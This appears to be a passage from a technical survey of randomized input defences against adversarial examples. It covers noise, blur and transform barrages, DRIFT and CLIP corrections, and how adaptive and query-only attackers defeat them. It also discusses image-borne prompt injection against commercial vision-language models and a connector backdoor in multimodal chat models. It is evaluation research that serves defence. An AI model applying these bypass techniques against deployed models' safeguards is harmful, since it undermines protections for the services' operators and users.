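Noise lowered the first row's figures by 0.1 to 1.6 points. For every model, this drop is smaller than the difference between the two results for unaltered pictures, so the test gives no evidence that the noise helped. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted far better than the other two models with or without noise. The three commercial models ran with the hosting service's additional filters switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with newer models, whose rates may differ.

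The noise fails because it is small compared with the contrast of the text. Black letters on white differ from their background by 255 steps, while Gaussian noise at σ = 0.12 typically moves a pixel by about 31. It pushes a pixel past the midpoint between black and white only about once in 65,000 draws, and each stroke of a letter covers many pixels.

A noise defence also assumes that the attack is more fragile than the picture's content, but here the attack is part of that content. A model that can still read a noisy road sign or receipt can also read a noisy instruction, and training it on noisy pictures should make it better at reading both. SmoothGuard's clustering can't help either, because all ten copies contain the same readable sentence.

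Heavy blur and tiny letters reduce the attack's success because they make the text hard to read. But blurring every picture also makes legitimate documents unreadable, and an attacker can respond with larger letters. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the distance between each picture's embedding and that of the typed prompt. Heavy blur increased the average distance from 1.110 to 1.244, while noise slightly reduced it, to 1.078.

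Writing an instruction in a picture helps the attacker against some models but not others. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' test, typed text worked much better against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found the opposite tendency in three other tests, one for each model it studied. Putting the whole instruction in the picture raised the success rate by about seven points on average, compared with typed requests and with pictures that contained only a key phrase or illustration, and the rate rose in 126 of 156 comparisons.

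Defences against this attack have to deal with the text itself. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which misleading text makes a model answer a question about the picture wrongly. The method finds the text most likely to affect the answer and replaces it with unrelated words. It does this twice, with different words each time, and checks whether the answers agree. Lu and colleagues report a recovery rate of 67.9–75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5–1.1% across four models. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it also works with commercial services.

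## Tests against attackers who plan for the noise

Most of the recoveries described so far came from attacks built against the undefended model. Attackers who adapt to the defence have repeatedly overturned strong first results for random defences. To judge a test of this kind, a reader needs to know whether the attacker computed gradients through the whole defended system and how many random draws the attacker averaged at each step.

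### The defences of 2018 and a cheaper way to break them

In 2018, Guo and colleagues published their input transformations, and Xie and colleagues published a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Sitawarin and colleagues note that the resizing defence had come second in a robustness competition at the NeurIPS 2017 conference, although its designers hadn't tested it against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke both defences the same year. Their attack took 1,000 steps and averaged gradients over 30 random draws of the defence at each step, for a total of 30,000 gradient computations per image. It always succeeded.

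For several years, most researchers took this to mean that breaking a random defence requires EOT. Gao and colleagues tested this by repeating the published attacks on these two defences and on three others, one each by the groups of Dhillon, Xiao and Roth. They kept the original code but used only one random draw per step, changing the number and size of the steps where necessary.

| Defence | Original attack, steps × draws | Success | Steps with one draw each | Success |
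|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

An attack broke the resizing defence with 200 gradient computations, a 150th of the original number. Gao and colleagues found the same with their own defence, which rotates each photograph by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. With 50 gradient computations and a budget of 8/255, ten steps with five random draws each did exactly as well as 50 steps with one draw each. Both changed every label and, in targeted attacks, produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 99% of the time.

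These single-draw attacks are still adaptive, because each step passes through the defence. They only leave out the averaging.

### How small steps replace averaging

A calculation for a single pixel shows why the averaging is often unnecessary. Suppose the attacker should brighten the pixel, but the gradient from one random draw points the right way only 55% of the time. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, the pixel moves up and down between its limits but spends somewhat more time near the top. In the long run it averages about 4/255 above its original value, so the attacker gets half the effect of the full budget.

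If q is the chance of a step in the right direction and α the size of the step, the average gap between the pixel and its upper limit is about

α(1 − q)/(2q − 1),

as long as the lower limit is far enough away not to matter. Averaging ten draws raises q from 55% to about 65% and shrinks the gap to 1.1/255. Keeping a single draw and cutting the step to a quarter also shrinks it to 1.1/255. The costs are similar too. The attacker needs about 260 gradient computations to move the pixel by 8/255 with averaging, and about 320 with small steps.

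This fits the results of Gao and colleagues, whose attack on the defence of Guo and colleagues worked with a step size 100 times smaller than the original. It also means a random defence can look strong merely because the evaluator used too large a step.

The equivalence weakens as the noise grows. When q is close to 50%, the steps have to be very small, and the best direction may change before the attacker has taken enough of them. Gao and colleagues found this with Gaussian noise on ImageNet, using networks trained on the same noise and perturbations of up to 8/255. At σ = 0.25, attacks with one draw per step did well if they ran for more steps. At σ = 0.5, a targeted attack with 100 steps of ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, while one with 1,000 steps of one draw each, the same total number of draws, succeeded on 34.8%.

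An attacker with more computation might do better than either figure, since both attacks used a thirtieth of the computation spent on the 2018 defences. The model may also have mislabelled some of the other 60%, because a targeted attack counts as a failure if the image gets a wrong label other than the target.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

After 2018, designers tried to make their defences more random. Zhang and Liang reported that Gaussian noise followed by rounding to a random palette outperformed every entry in the 2017 competition. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the attack used to test this defence only approximated its gradient, so the attack may have been too weak.

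Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, accepted that each simple transformation is weak and combined many of them. The Barrage has 25 transformations, including colour rounding, JPEG compression, zooming, swirling and shifts in colour and contrast. For each image, the software randomly selects up to ten and applies them in random order.

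One of the Barrage's 25 transforms adds Gaussian, Poisson, salt, pepper, salt-and-pepper or speckle noise, chosen with equal probability. Half the time, it draws separate noise for each colour channel. It generates the noise using scikit-image at its default strengths, which are σ = 0.1 for Gaussian and speckle noise and 5% of values for salt, pepper and salt-and-pepper noise. The Barrage also includes colour rounding, so it covers every noise in the earlier comparison except periodic noise.

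Raff and colleagues claimed an improvement in accuracy of up to 24 times over previous work. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, a post about the same research, gives the figures behind the claim. On attacked ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-50 with ten transformations was right 36% of the time, compared with 1.5% for an earlier adversarially trained network. The ratio is large mainly because the earlier network's accuracy was close to zero. The two networks also had different designs. The improvement is tenfold (57% against 5.5%) if the right label only has to be among the model's five best guesses. The defence reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 76% to 65%.

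This was a careful test by the standards of 2019. The attack averaged over 40 random draws at each step, and the same methods always beat each transformation used alone. Targeted attacks never succeeded against ten transformations used together.

NVIDIA's post also presents the amount of computing an attack needs as a form of protection, since running all the attacks took almost a year on one of the company's DGX servers. It compares this with cryptography, where breaking a code may be possible but require far too much computing. But that year covered a whole research programme, and an attacker may need only one picture. With 40 steps of 40 draws, the attacker has to transform 1,600 copies of it, which takes eight minutes at 0.3 seconds per copy.

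The designers also found that, with ten transformations, the directions of successive attack steps were nearly unrelated, with an average absolute cosine of 0.016. They concluded that no single change to a picture could survive so many combinations. However, two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of only about 0.002, so some signal was left. If each step's gradient is the true direction plus independent noise, a cosine of 0.016 means that the noise had about 60 times the energy of the signal, even after averaging 40 draws per step. Averaging about 2,500 draws would have made the two energies equal. A good direction may therefore have existed that the attack failed to find.

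### Exact gradients against the Barrage

Three years later, Sitawarin and colleagues repeated the test. The original code and weights weren't available, so they built and trained their own version. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and 40-step PGD with a budget of 16/255.

They suspected that the problem was the use of BPDA. Raff and colleagues had trained a small network to imitate each transformation and computed the attack's gradient through these imitations, even for transformations that already had a usable gradient. The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent, for different ways of computing the gradient.

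| Gradient | All transformations | Only those with a gradient of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Trained imitations (BPDA) | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Pretend that each transformation does nothing | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where possible, imitations elsewhere | 25.2 | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1 |
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |

Exact gradients cut the accuracy of the full defence from 52% to 25%, where guessing would score 10%. Attacks worked less well with the trained imitations than with no imitation. Sitawarin and colleagues give several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network can't reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further. The designers also trained the networks on unaltered images, but the attack gives them images that other transformations have already altered. And when ten approximations follow one another,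 a single bad one can spoil the whole gradient.

Attackers don't need a differentiable imitation of the noise, because they can calculate the gradient directly. Wherever the result isn't clipped, the gradient with respect to x is exactly 1 for additive noise, x + n, and the known factor 1 + n for speckle noise, x(1 + n).

Gao and colleagues tested the Barrage's noise transformation on its own, using ImageNet and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Attacks with ten steps of ten noise draws each and attacks with 100 steps of one draw each both succeeded nearly 100% of the time, even when targeted. Mixing several kinds of noise therefore gave no useful protection, even against an attacker who didn't average over draws at each step.

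### Gradient variance and the stronger attack

The Barrage's designers had chosen its settings by eye, so a better version might have withstood attack. Sitawarin and colleagues looked for one with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. They used only the transformations with exact gradients from their pool of 33, and set the search to maximize accuracy under attack. The defence averages the class probabilities from many transformed copies of each image.

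Accuracy was 89.0% on clean Imagenette pictures and 70.8% under standard PGD with EOT. The researchers then improved the attack, which reduced accuracy to 6.3%, worse than guessing.

They attribute the difference to gradient variance, meaning how much the computed gradient changes from one set of draws to the next. For smooth, convex problems, the error left after T steps shrinks roughly as

1/T + s/√T,

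where s is the typical size of the random error in each gradient. Once the second term dominates, halving s saves three quarters of the steps. A neural network isn't a convex problem, so the formula is only a guide, but in their experiments the attacks with the lowest variance were also the strongest.

Standard EOT has a high variance partly because of its loss function. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each draw's gradient is weighted by how wrong the model already is. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 99% on one draw and 1% on another, the second draw counts 99 times as much. The average over ten draws can then depend mostly on the draws that the attack has already won. Sitawarin and colleagues instead average the model's raw class scores over the draws and use

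L = (highest average score of any wrong class) − (average score of the correct class),

which gives every draw equal weight.

They also gave more weight to the part of the gradient that travels through the network's shortcut connections, because that part is more consistent between noise draws. They added momentum, so that each step follows a running average of earlier gradients and reuses the noise draws used to compute them. They kept six averages with different memory lengths to avoid tuning a single length.

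Each change made the attack stronger. Accuracy fell to 23% with momentum alone, and to 51% with the new loss and the shortcut weighting but no momentum. The full attack averaged only ten draws per step but needed more than 1,000 steps before its success levelled off, so a test of 40 or 100 steps would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

AutoAttack was the weakest attack. Even combined with EOT, it left accuracy at 85.5%, less than four points below accuracy on clean images. Most of its component attacks stop as soon as the model misclassifies the image once. With a random defence, that misclassification may be due to chance, and the model may classify the same image correctly when the noise is drawn again. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore poor evidence that a random defence works.

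The size of the error also varies, so readers can't apply a fixed correction to older results. On CIFAR-10, the standard attack left 33.8% accuracy and the stronger one left 29.9%.

Random transformations didn't combine well with adversarial training either. After training on attacked pictures, the random defence reached 8.7% accuracy under attack on Imagenette and 41.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.1% and 45.3% for adversarial training without randomness. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to the computation that strong attacks require, which limited training to 50 attack steps per picture, too few to find good adversarial examples.

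### Training the model on the defence's own noise

Gao and colleagues also measured how retraining a model on the defence's transformations affects its security. They attacked a ResNet-34 with 96.9% accuracy on Imagenette before, during and after retraining. Each test included the defence in the attack and used a vote over 500 copies.

With up to six Barrage transformations, retraining brought clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 or more, targeted attacks were almost impossible before retraining but became much more successful as it progressed. The paper's theorem on invariance predicts an increase.

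Before retraining, the network resisted targeted attacks partly because the noise made it misclassify images, and its wrong answers were seldom the particular one an attacker wanted.

### DRIFT and disagreeing gradients

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) design a defence whose gradients vary between random draws. They argue that random defences fail because the gradients from different draws point in largely the same direction, which EOT can then find. Their defence sends each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random. Each filter adds a learned correction to the image, and training penalizes the squared cosine between the gradients of different filters. The filters also train on adversarial examples built against the model without filters, whose weights stay fixed.

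Guesmi and Shafique compared DRIFT with the Barrage on four ImageNet networks, using attacks with a budget of 4/255, 40 steps and five draws per step. The Barrage, with five transformations, kept 5% to 11% accuracy under PGD and 0% to 9% under AutoAttack. DRIFT kept 54% to 64% under PGD and 51% to 61% under AutoAttack.

DRIFT's figures in that comparison come from an attack that used BPDA, approximating gradients by assuming that each filter returns its input unchanged. The filters consist of ordinary network layers, so their exact gradients are available. When PGD used the exact gradients, accuracy was 48% to 57%. Approximate gradients had made DRIFT look stronger, as they did for the defence in the original Barrage test.

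Five draws weren't enough either. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, Guesmi and Shafique report how accuracy depends on the number of draws (in percent):

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| 2/255 | 74.6 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
| 4/255 | 57.6 | 44.4 | 38.6 |
| 8/255 | 37.5 | 24.8 | 18.5 |

At 4/255, accuracy still fell by almost six points when the number of draws rose from 10 to 20. Because DRIFT has only four filters, an attacker can run each one once instead of sampling them, and get the exact average gradient from four computations. That is fewer than the five random draws in the main test, which on average include only about three different filters.

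Differences between the four gradients also offer limited protection in theory. Even if the gradients were completely unrelated, the best single change against all four filters would, to a first approximation, raise each filter's loss by half as much as a change aimed at that filter alone. An attack of 4/255 would then affect each filter like an attack of 2/255, and in Xing and colleagues' tests, an attack of 1/255 cut undefended CLIP's accuracy to only 2.7%. Halving the effect again would take 16 filters, but Guesmi and Shafique recommend three to five.

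Separating the gradients made a large difference in their tests. On one network, filters trained without separation kept 75.7% accuracy against an unaware attacker and 3.7% against an adaptive one. With separation, the figures were 76.2% and 53.8%. Testing only against unaware attackers would have missed this difference. It is still unclear whether separation removes adversarial examples or only makes them harder for PGD to find. Running the lower-variance attack of Sitawarin and colleagues with all four filters at every step would be a good way to find out.

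### Adaptive attacks on defences for CLIP

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects CLIP's embeddings much as the noise-based methods do, but with fixed transformations. It makes five copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees each way, and moves the original embedding seven times the distance to their average. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) It applies the correction only if the copies' embeddings have all shifted in similar directions, with an average cosine above 0.85.

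Against ten-step PGD at 4/255, ATAC correctly classified 80.9% of attacked images and 60.2% of clean ones, averaged over 13 datasets. The higher score under attack again depended on PGD pushing the embedding directly away from the correct label. Su and Balogh changed the attack without giving the attacker any knowledge of the defence. Accuracy on six datasets fell from 81.4% to 54.1% when they stopped PGD as soon as the label changed, and to 35.4% when they used targeted attacks.

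Next they built two attacks that did. To obtain a gradient through the yes-or-no decision, they replaced it with a smooth one that applies a share

g = 1/(1 + e^(−40(τ − 0.85)))

of the correction, where τ is the average cosine. One attack tries to keep the correction switched off. The other deliberately switches it on and optimizes the image so that the corrected embedding has the wrong label. Accuracy on six datasets fell from 76.7% to 24.3% under the first attack and to 7.2% under the second. The transformations are fixed, so there was no randomness to average over. Both attacks ran for only ten steps, and longer ones might leave even less.

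Su and Balogh also tested Xing and colleagues' counterattack defence with its weak-noise trigger. Their attacks estimated the drift from 40 noise draws at each step and included a simplified counterattack. Accuracy fell from 16.5% to 2.8% under an attack designed to keep the counterattack off, and to 1.3% under one that switches it on, based on an idea from Xing and colleagues' paper. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 240 images per dataset, which is more than enough to detect a drop of this size.

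In both defences, the more damaging attack switched the correction on. Malik and colleagues' drift gate probably has the same weakness.

An adaptive test of plain noise in front of CLIP would be simple because the gradient passes straight through the addition. Malik and colleagues also used weaker noise (σ = 0.12) than the σ = 0.25 at which Gao and colleagues found single draws of noise sufficient for an attack. However, the networks Gao and colleagues attacked had been trained on noise and CLIP had not, so CLIP may be harder to attack through noise and may also make more mistakes on clean pictures.

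### Rounding, blur and compression in front of a poisoned chat model

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied chat models that developers assemble from public parts. The attacker supplies the connector, the small network between the encoder and the language model, and trains it so that any embedding in one region makes the model output a fixed sentence. The attacker then alters an ordinary picture by up to 32/255 so that its embedding lands in that region.

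The researchers applied three kinds of transformation to the inputs of one such model, PandaGPT. The table shows the attack's success rate, in percent, when the attacker ignored the transformation and when they accounted for it.

| Transformation | Attacker ignores it | Attacker includes it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Blur, width 0.5 | 29.5 | 98.0 |
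| Blur, width 1.5 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 82.0 | 98.8 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.0 | 99.0 |

Rounding to 4 bits stopped every attack by an attacker unaware of the defence, but almost none by an adaptive attacker. Wang and colleagues computed the exact gradient for blur, and used a smooth approximation for JPEG and the simplest form of BPDA for rounding. None of the three transformations is random, so the attacks didn't need to average over random draws.

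The large budget makes rounding especially easy to defeat. With 4 bits, the levels are 17 steps apart, so an attacker who can move a value by up to 32 steps can usually choose among three or four levels. If the attacker puts every value on a level, rounding changes nothing. With a budget of 4/255, only about half of all values could reach a level. These results therefore don't show how well an adaptive attack would do against rounding at the smaller budgets common in tests of classifiers.

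Belousov and colleagues' informed test of dithering left the blur out of the attack. Blur hardly hindered Wang and colleagues' adaptive attacker, which adds to the doubts about that test.

### How to test a random defence

The amount of computation behind these results differs widely. The table lists the main adaptive tests.

| Test | Defence | Gradient | Steps | Draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
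| Athalye and colleagues | Random resizing and padding | Through the whole defence | 1,000 | 30 |
| Raff and colleagues | Barrage | Through trained imitations | 40 | 40 |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Tuned transformations | Exact | Over 1,000 | 10 |
| Gao and colleagues | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Exact | 100 | 10 |
| Guesmi and Shafique | DRIFT | Exact or BPDA | 40 | 5 to 20 |
| Su and Balogh | Counterattack for CLIP | Simplified, with a smooth gate | 10 | 40, to estimate drift |

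The main test of DRIFT used 200 gradient computations per image, compared with 30,000 in 2018 and more than 10,000 in the attack that broke the tuned transformations. Hardware has improved greatly since 2018, so the computation required is a weak reason for a smaller test of a defence like DRIFT, which runs in less than a thousandth of a second per image. It is a better reason for smaller tests of diffusion defences. Guesmi and Shafique lacked the memory to compute a complete gradient through DiffPure, so the 36% to 43% they report for it is an upper estimate.

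A reliable test uses exact gradients wherever they exist. For steps such as rounding, the evaluator should compare any trained imitation with treating the step as if it did nothing, because the latter worked better on the Barrage. The evaluator should then increase the number of noise draws and attack steps until accuracy stops falling, and publish the whole curve. Gao and colleagues recommend tuning ordinary PGD first, including its step size, before adding anything more complicated. If plain PGD already succeeds, reporting only an elaborate attack falsely suggests that weaker attackers would fail.

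A test may be weak if accuracy rises with the attack budget, if accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy, or if AutoAttack lowers accuracy less than plain PGD does. The last happened with DiffPure, where AutoAttack left 41% to 43% accuracy and PGD left 36% to 38%.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack when the model's answers are random. Sitawarin and colleagues build each adversarial image once and average the accuracy over ten fresh runs of the defence, which suits an attacker who gets only one try. They also mention a stricter rule, which they say may be more realistic in some settings, where the attack succeeds if any of several tries produces a wrong answer. This rule can greatly lower the measured accuracy of a defence that uses one noisy copy per answer. If such a model labels an attacked picture correctly 94% of the time, it will get ten separate submissions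 all right only 54% of the time.

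## Attackers who can only send queries, and evidence from deployed services

The practical case for noise is strongest against attackers who can only send images to a service. They have to learn how each pixel affects the model's answer by comparing answers, and fresh noise on every query makes those comparisons less reliable. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate each pixel's effect, even through noise.

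Most query attacks use the scores that a service returns with its labels. In one type, which includes the well-known NES attack, the attacker submits an image and a slightly altered copy, notes how much the score of the correct label changed, and repeats this with many random alterations. The results give an estimate of the gradient, which the attacker then follows as in PGD. In a search attack, the attacker keeps an alteration only if it lowers the score. The Square attack, for example, changes the colour of a randomly placed square at each attempt. Dashtbani, Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, used Square to fool an undefended ImageNet network on every test image, with an average of 74 queries. According to them, attacks that use only labels need thousands of queries.

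### What noise costs the attacker

Suppose the attacker adds a random probe μu to the image, where each value of u comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation ν to every query. If the score is nearly linear around the image, with gradient g, the two answers differ by

μ g·u + ν g·v₁ − ν g·v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the noise draws in the two queries. The first term is the attacker's signal, with variance μ²‖g‖². The other two are noise, with a combined variance of 2ν²‖g‖². Averaging M repeats of the comparison divides the noise variance by M, so signal and noise are equal when

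M = 2ν²/μ².

With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.01, M is 8. A single comparison has the right sign 61% of the time, the average of eight comparisons 75% of the time, and the average of eighty 90% of the time.

An attacker estimating a gradient does better by never repeating a probe. For a fixed number of comparisons, the squared error of the estimate is proportional to M + 2ν²/μ², where M is the number of times each probe is sent, so the error is smallest when M = 1. At these settings the error is nine times what it would be without noise, and making nine times as many comparisons removes the difference. The noise therefore means the attack needs eight or nine times as many queries, but doesn't prevent it.

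The calculation assumes that the score is nearly linear over these distances and that each query gets independent noise. A defender could break the second assumption by computing the noise from the image file, so that the same file always gets the same noise. But the attacker could then get new noise by changing one pixel by one step.

The number of repeats an attacker needs depends heavily on the size of the probe, which the attacker chooses. At ν = 0.02, a probe of 0.001 would need 800 repeats, while a probe of 0.05 would need none. The attacker can enlarge the probe only so far, because scores stop being linear over longer distances. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) observed both effects in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 barely hindered NES when the probe was the same size. On ImageNet, raising the probe from 0.01 to 0.05 increased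 NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

### The first defences built on weak noise

Qin and colleagues called their method random noise defence. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed nearly the same method, which takes one line of code. Both groups used ν = 0.01 or 0.02, about 2.6 or 5.1 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The usual attack budget in this literature is 0.05, or 12.75 steps, so the noise is too weak to undo a finished adversarial example and has to stop the attacker from finding one.

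Weak noise lowers accuracy only slightly. Byun and colleagues measured 76.1% on ImageNet without noise, 75.5% at ν = 0.01 and 73.9% at ν = 0.02.

Qin and colleagues tuned the probe size and the number of repeats for each attack. With ν = 0.02 on an ImageNet network, the search attack SimBA failed on 61% of images, compared with 28% without noise. Square failed on only 10% with the same noise. Noise worked better on an adversarially trained network, where ν = 0.05 raised Square's failure rate from 16% to 39% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.6% to 58.2%.

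Both groups argued that averaging gives the attacker only limited help. Byun and colleagues point out that a non-linear model's average score over noisy copies of an image differs from its score on the clean image. In one of their examples, the score F(x) = x·x has an average of x·x + dν² under noise, where d is the number of pixel values. But the extra term is the same for every image, so it cancels when the attacker compares two images. The attacker also doesn't need the noiseless score, because the service they want to fool adds noise.

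Qin and colleagues derived an upper bound on the attacker's error that stays high no matter how many answers the attacker averages. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object that a defender needs a lower bound, because an upper bound can't rule out a faster attack.

The main experiment on averaging was also a weak test of gradient attacks. Qin and colleagues used noise of 0.02 with probes of 0.001, the combination that needs 800 repeats, and averaged at most ten. With the total held at 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers raised NES's failure rate on ImageNet from 76% to 78%, as the calculation predicts when repeats replace new probes. (On CIFAR-10 it fell slightly, from 48% to 44%.)

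Averaging helped Square much more, cutting its failure rate on ImageNet from 35% to 17% with the same number of queries. A likely reason is that a search attack keeps track of the lowest score so far. Noise can make one score misleadingly low, so that real improvements then fail to beat it, and averaging makes this rarer.

### Input noise in tests from 2026

Dashtbani and colleagues tested input noise as a defence against five attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with up to 10,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

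| Attack | No defence | ν = 0.01 | ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3 | 97.0 | 83.8 |
| Square | 100 | 85.9 | 75.5 |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2 | 77.0 | 67.6 |
| SignHunter | 100 | 64.5 | 52.2 |
| Bandit | 99.6 | 53.2 | 53.3 |

Among the attacks that had almost always worked without the defence, NES was weakened least. It combines 60 probes at each step, so it averages out much of the noise without being modified. At ν = 0.01, its successful attacks averaged 2,092 queries, up from 1,406. Many papers test noise defences mainly or only against Square. Judging by this table, that can make a defence look stronger than it is.

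On CIFAR-10, Dashtbani and colleagues let the Square attack average several of the model's answers at each of 1,000 steps. Averaging ten answers raised its success rate from 57% to 83% at ν = 0.01, and from 57% to 74% at ν = 0.02. Part of the gain comes from allowing ten times as many queries, but successful attacks needed only about 1,800 queries on average at ν = 0.01 and 2,500 at ν = 0.02.

Results also depend on how the attacker sets up Square. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, report a success rate of 81% on CIFAR-10 without averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues measured 57% with the same network design, noise level and limit of 1,000 queries. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Javeri and colleagues found that noise lowered Square's success rate only from 99% to 83%.

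Fu and colleagues obtained results more favourable to noise. With 2,500 queries per image, the Square attack reduced an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy to 1.6%. Noise raised this to 46.4% at ν = 0.01 and 53.3% at ν = 0.02, counting only images that the network had classified correctly without noise.

They also tried three other tactics, including sometimes accepting a worse image to escape a dead end. None lowered the noisy networks' accuracy by more than 0.2 points. But none of these tactics averages the network's answers to repeated queries, which is the obvious way to counter noise. Two of them are also weak attacks even with no defence, leaving the first network with 36% and 58% accuracy.

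### Random crops and rotations

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, measured robust accuracy of 53.5% on CIFAR-10 and 18.1% on ImageNet with random noise defence. The networks were adversarially trained and scored 32.2% and 9.8% without noise, so the noise added about 21 and 8 points. The attacker ran the Square attack for 10,000 steps and averaged ten answers at each step, for a total of 100,000 queries.

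Ali and colleagues propose moving the pixels instead of adding noise to them. One defence crops the picture at random, with a limit of 80%, and enlarges it to its original size. The other rotates the picture by up to 10 degrees either way. Both defences combine the model's answers for ten random versions of the picture.

| Defence, added to adversarial training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
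|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 32.2 | 61.6 | 9.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 87.8 | 53.5 | 56.7 | 18.1 |
| Crop and resize | 88.1 | 53.5 | 59.9 | 27.5 |
| Rotation | 88.7 | 54.4 | 59.1 | 25.6 |

The methods performed almost equally on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet cropping and rotation gave more protection than noise and reduced clean accuracy less. Both networks had been trained on random crops, and the CIFAR-10 network on rotations too.

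The benefit remained when attackers averaged 50 answers per step or used up to 500,000 queries. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 36.1% without a random defence, 46.1% with noise and 49.8% with random rotation. The randomness matters, because rotating every picture by exactly 10 degrees lowered accuracy to 26.6%.

Much of the protection disappeared when the defender used one random version per answer instead of combining 50. Noise then gave 37.4%, rotation 39.0%, and cropping 26.4%, well below the undefended network. An attack counts as successful if the service mislabels the image at any step, so a defence with random answers gives the attacker up to 10,000 chances to get a wrong label by luck.

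However, Qin and colleagues warn that combining answers gives the attacker a more accurate estimate of the gradient. In Ali and colleagues' test, each query returned the scores for one random version. If a real service instead returned the average scores of ten versions, it would do the averaging for the attacker, who could get from 10,000 queries the information that took 100,000 in the test.

### Changing the scores instead of the picture

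Several newer defences alter the scores that the service returns instead of the image. They keep the top label, so they do not reduce accuracy, but they make the reported confidence less reliable. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the model's raw scores by a random number, for example between 0.5 and 10. The Square attack, when it averaged ten answers, succeeded on 55% of CIFAR-10 images against this defence, compared with 74% to 83% against input noise.

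An attacker may be able to cancel this multiplier without averaging. If the service returns probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for three labels, the ratio

log(p₁/p₂) / log(p₁/p₃)

is the same whatever the multiplier, and it falls to zero as the second label catches up with the first. The attacker could minimize this ratio instead of the usual score, as long as the service reports enough digits. Dashtbani and colleagues' adaptive test averages the scores and doesn't use such a ratio.

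An earlier defence of this kind, AAA, changes the scores it returns so that an attacker's progress looks like failure. Dashtbani and colleagues raised the success rate of the Square attack against AAA from 46% to 81% by reversing the direction of the search whenever it stalled. Fu and colleagues broke AAA in much the same way. Their replacement makes the reported score jump between two curves. It kept at least 60.9% accuracy under all four of their tactics on the network where input noise kept 46.4%.

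Both groups acknowledge that altering the scores gives no protection against an attacker who uses only the labels. Input noise can still help against such an attacker. Byun and colleagues explain that label-only attacks work close to the boundary between two classes, where even weak noise can change the label and mislead the attacker.

### Whether the defence can stay secret

A query attacker can detect random noise by sending the same picture twice and comparing the scores. A completely black picture then helps to identify the type, because Gaussian and impulse noise change it and make the scores vary, while shot and speckle noise leave it black and the scores stay the same. Identical scores for two pictures that differ by one brightness step reveal plain rounding. These tests need only a few queries.

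Attackers can probe fixed processing steps in the same way. Ali and colleagues describe 2022 work by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, who found that resizing, cropping or rounding the input weakened label-only attacks only while the attacker didn't know about the step. Their method is to first work out which steps the service applies, then include those steps in the attack. The 2022 work didn't cover random steps.

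Transfer attacks are built on the attacker's own model, so they don't need to probe the target. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine of them against 181 models. On ImageNet, attacks built on an undefended model raised the average error rate of undefended targets from 24% to 57%, but those built on a defended model raised it only to about 30% to 32%. For defended targets, attacks built on an undefended model raised the error rate from 28.3% to 30.0%, and those built on a defended model raised it to as much as 32.7%.

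The attacker therefore benefits only slightly from knowing whether the target has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that hiding this fact gains the defender at most about one percentage point. When the attacker can choose the best of the nine attacks, the gain is 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. They compared defended with undefended models in general, so the benefit of hiding input noise in particular could be different.

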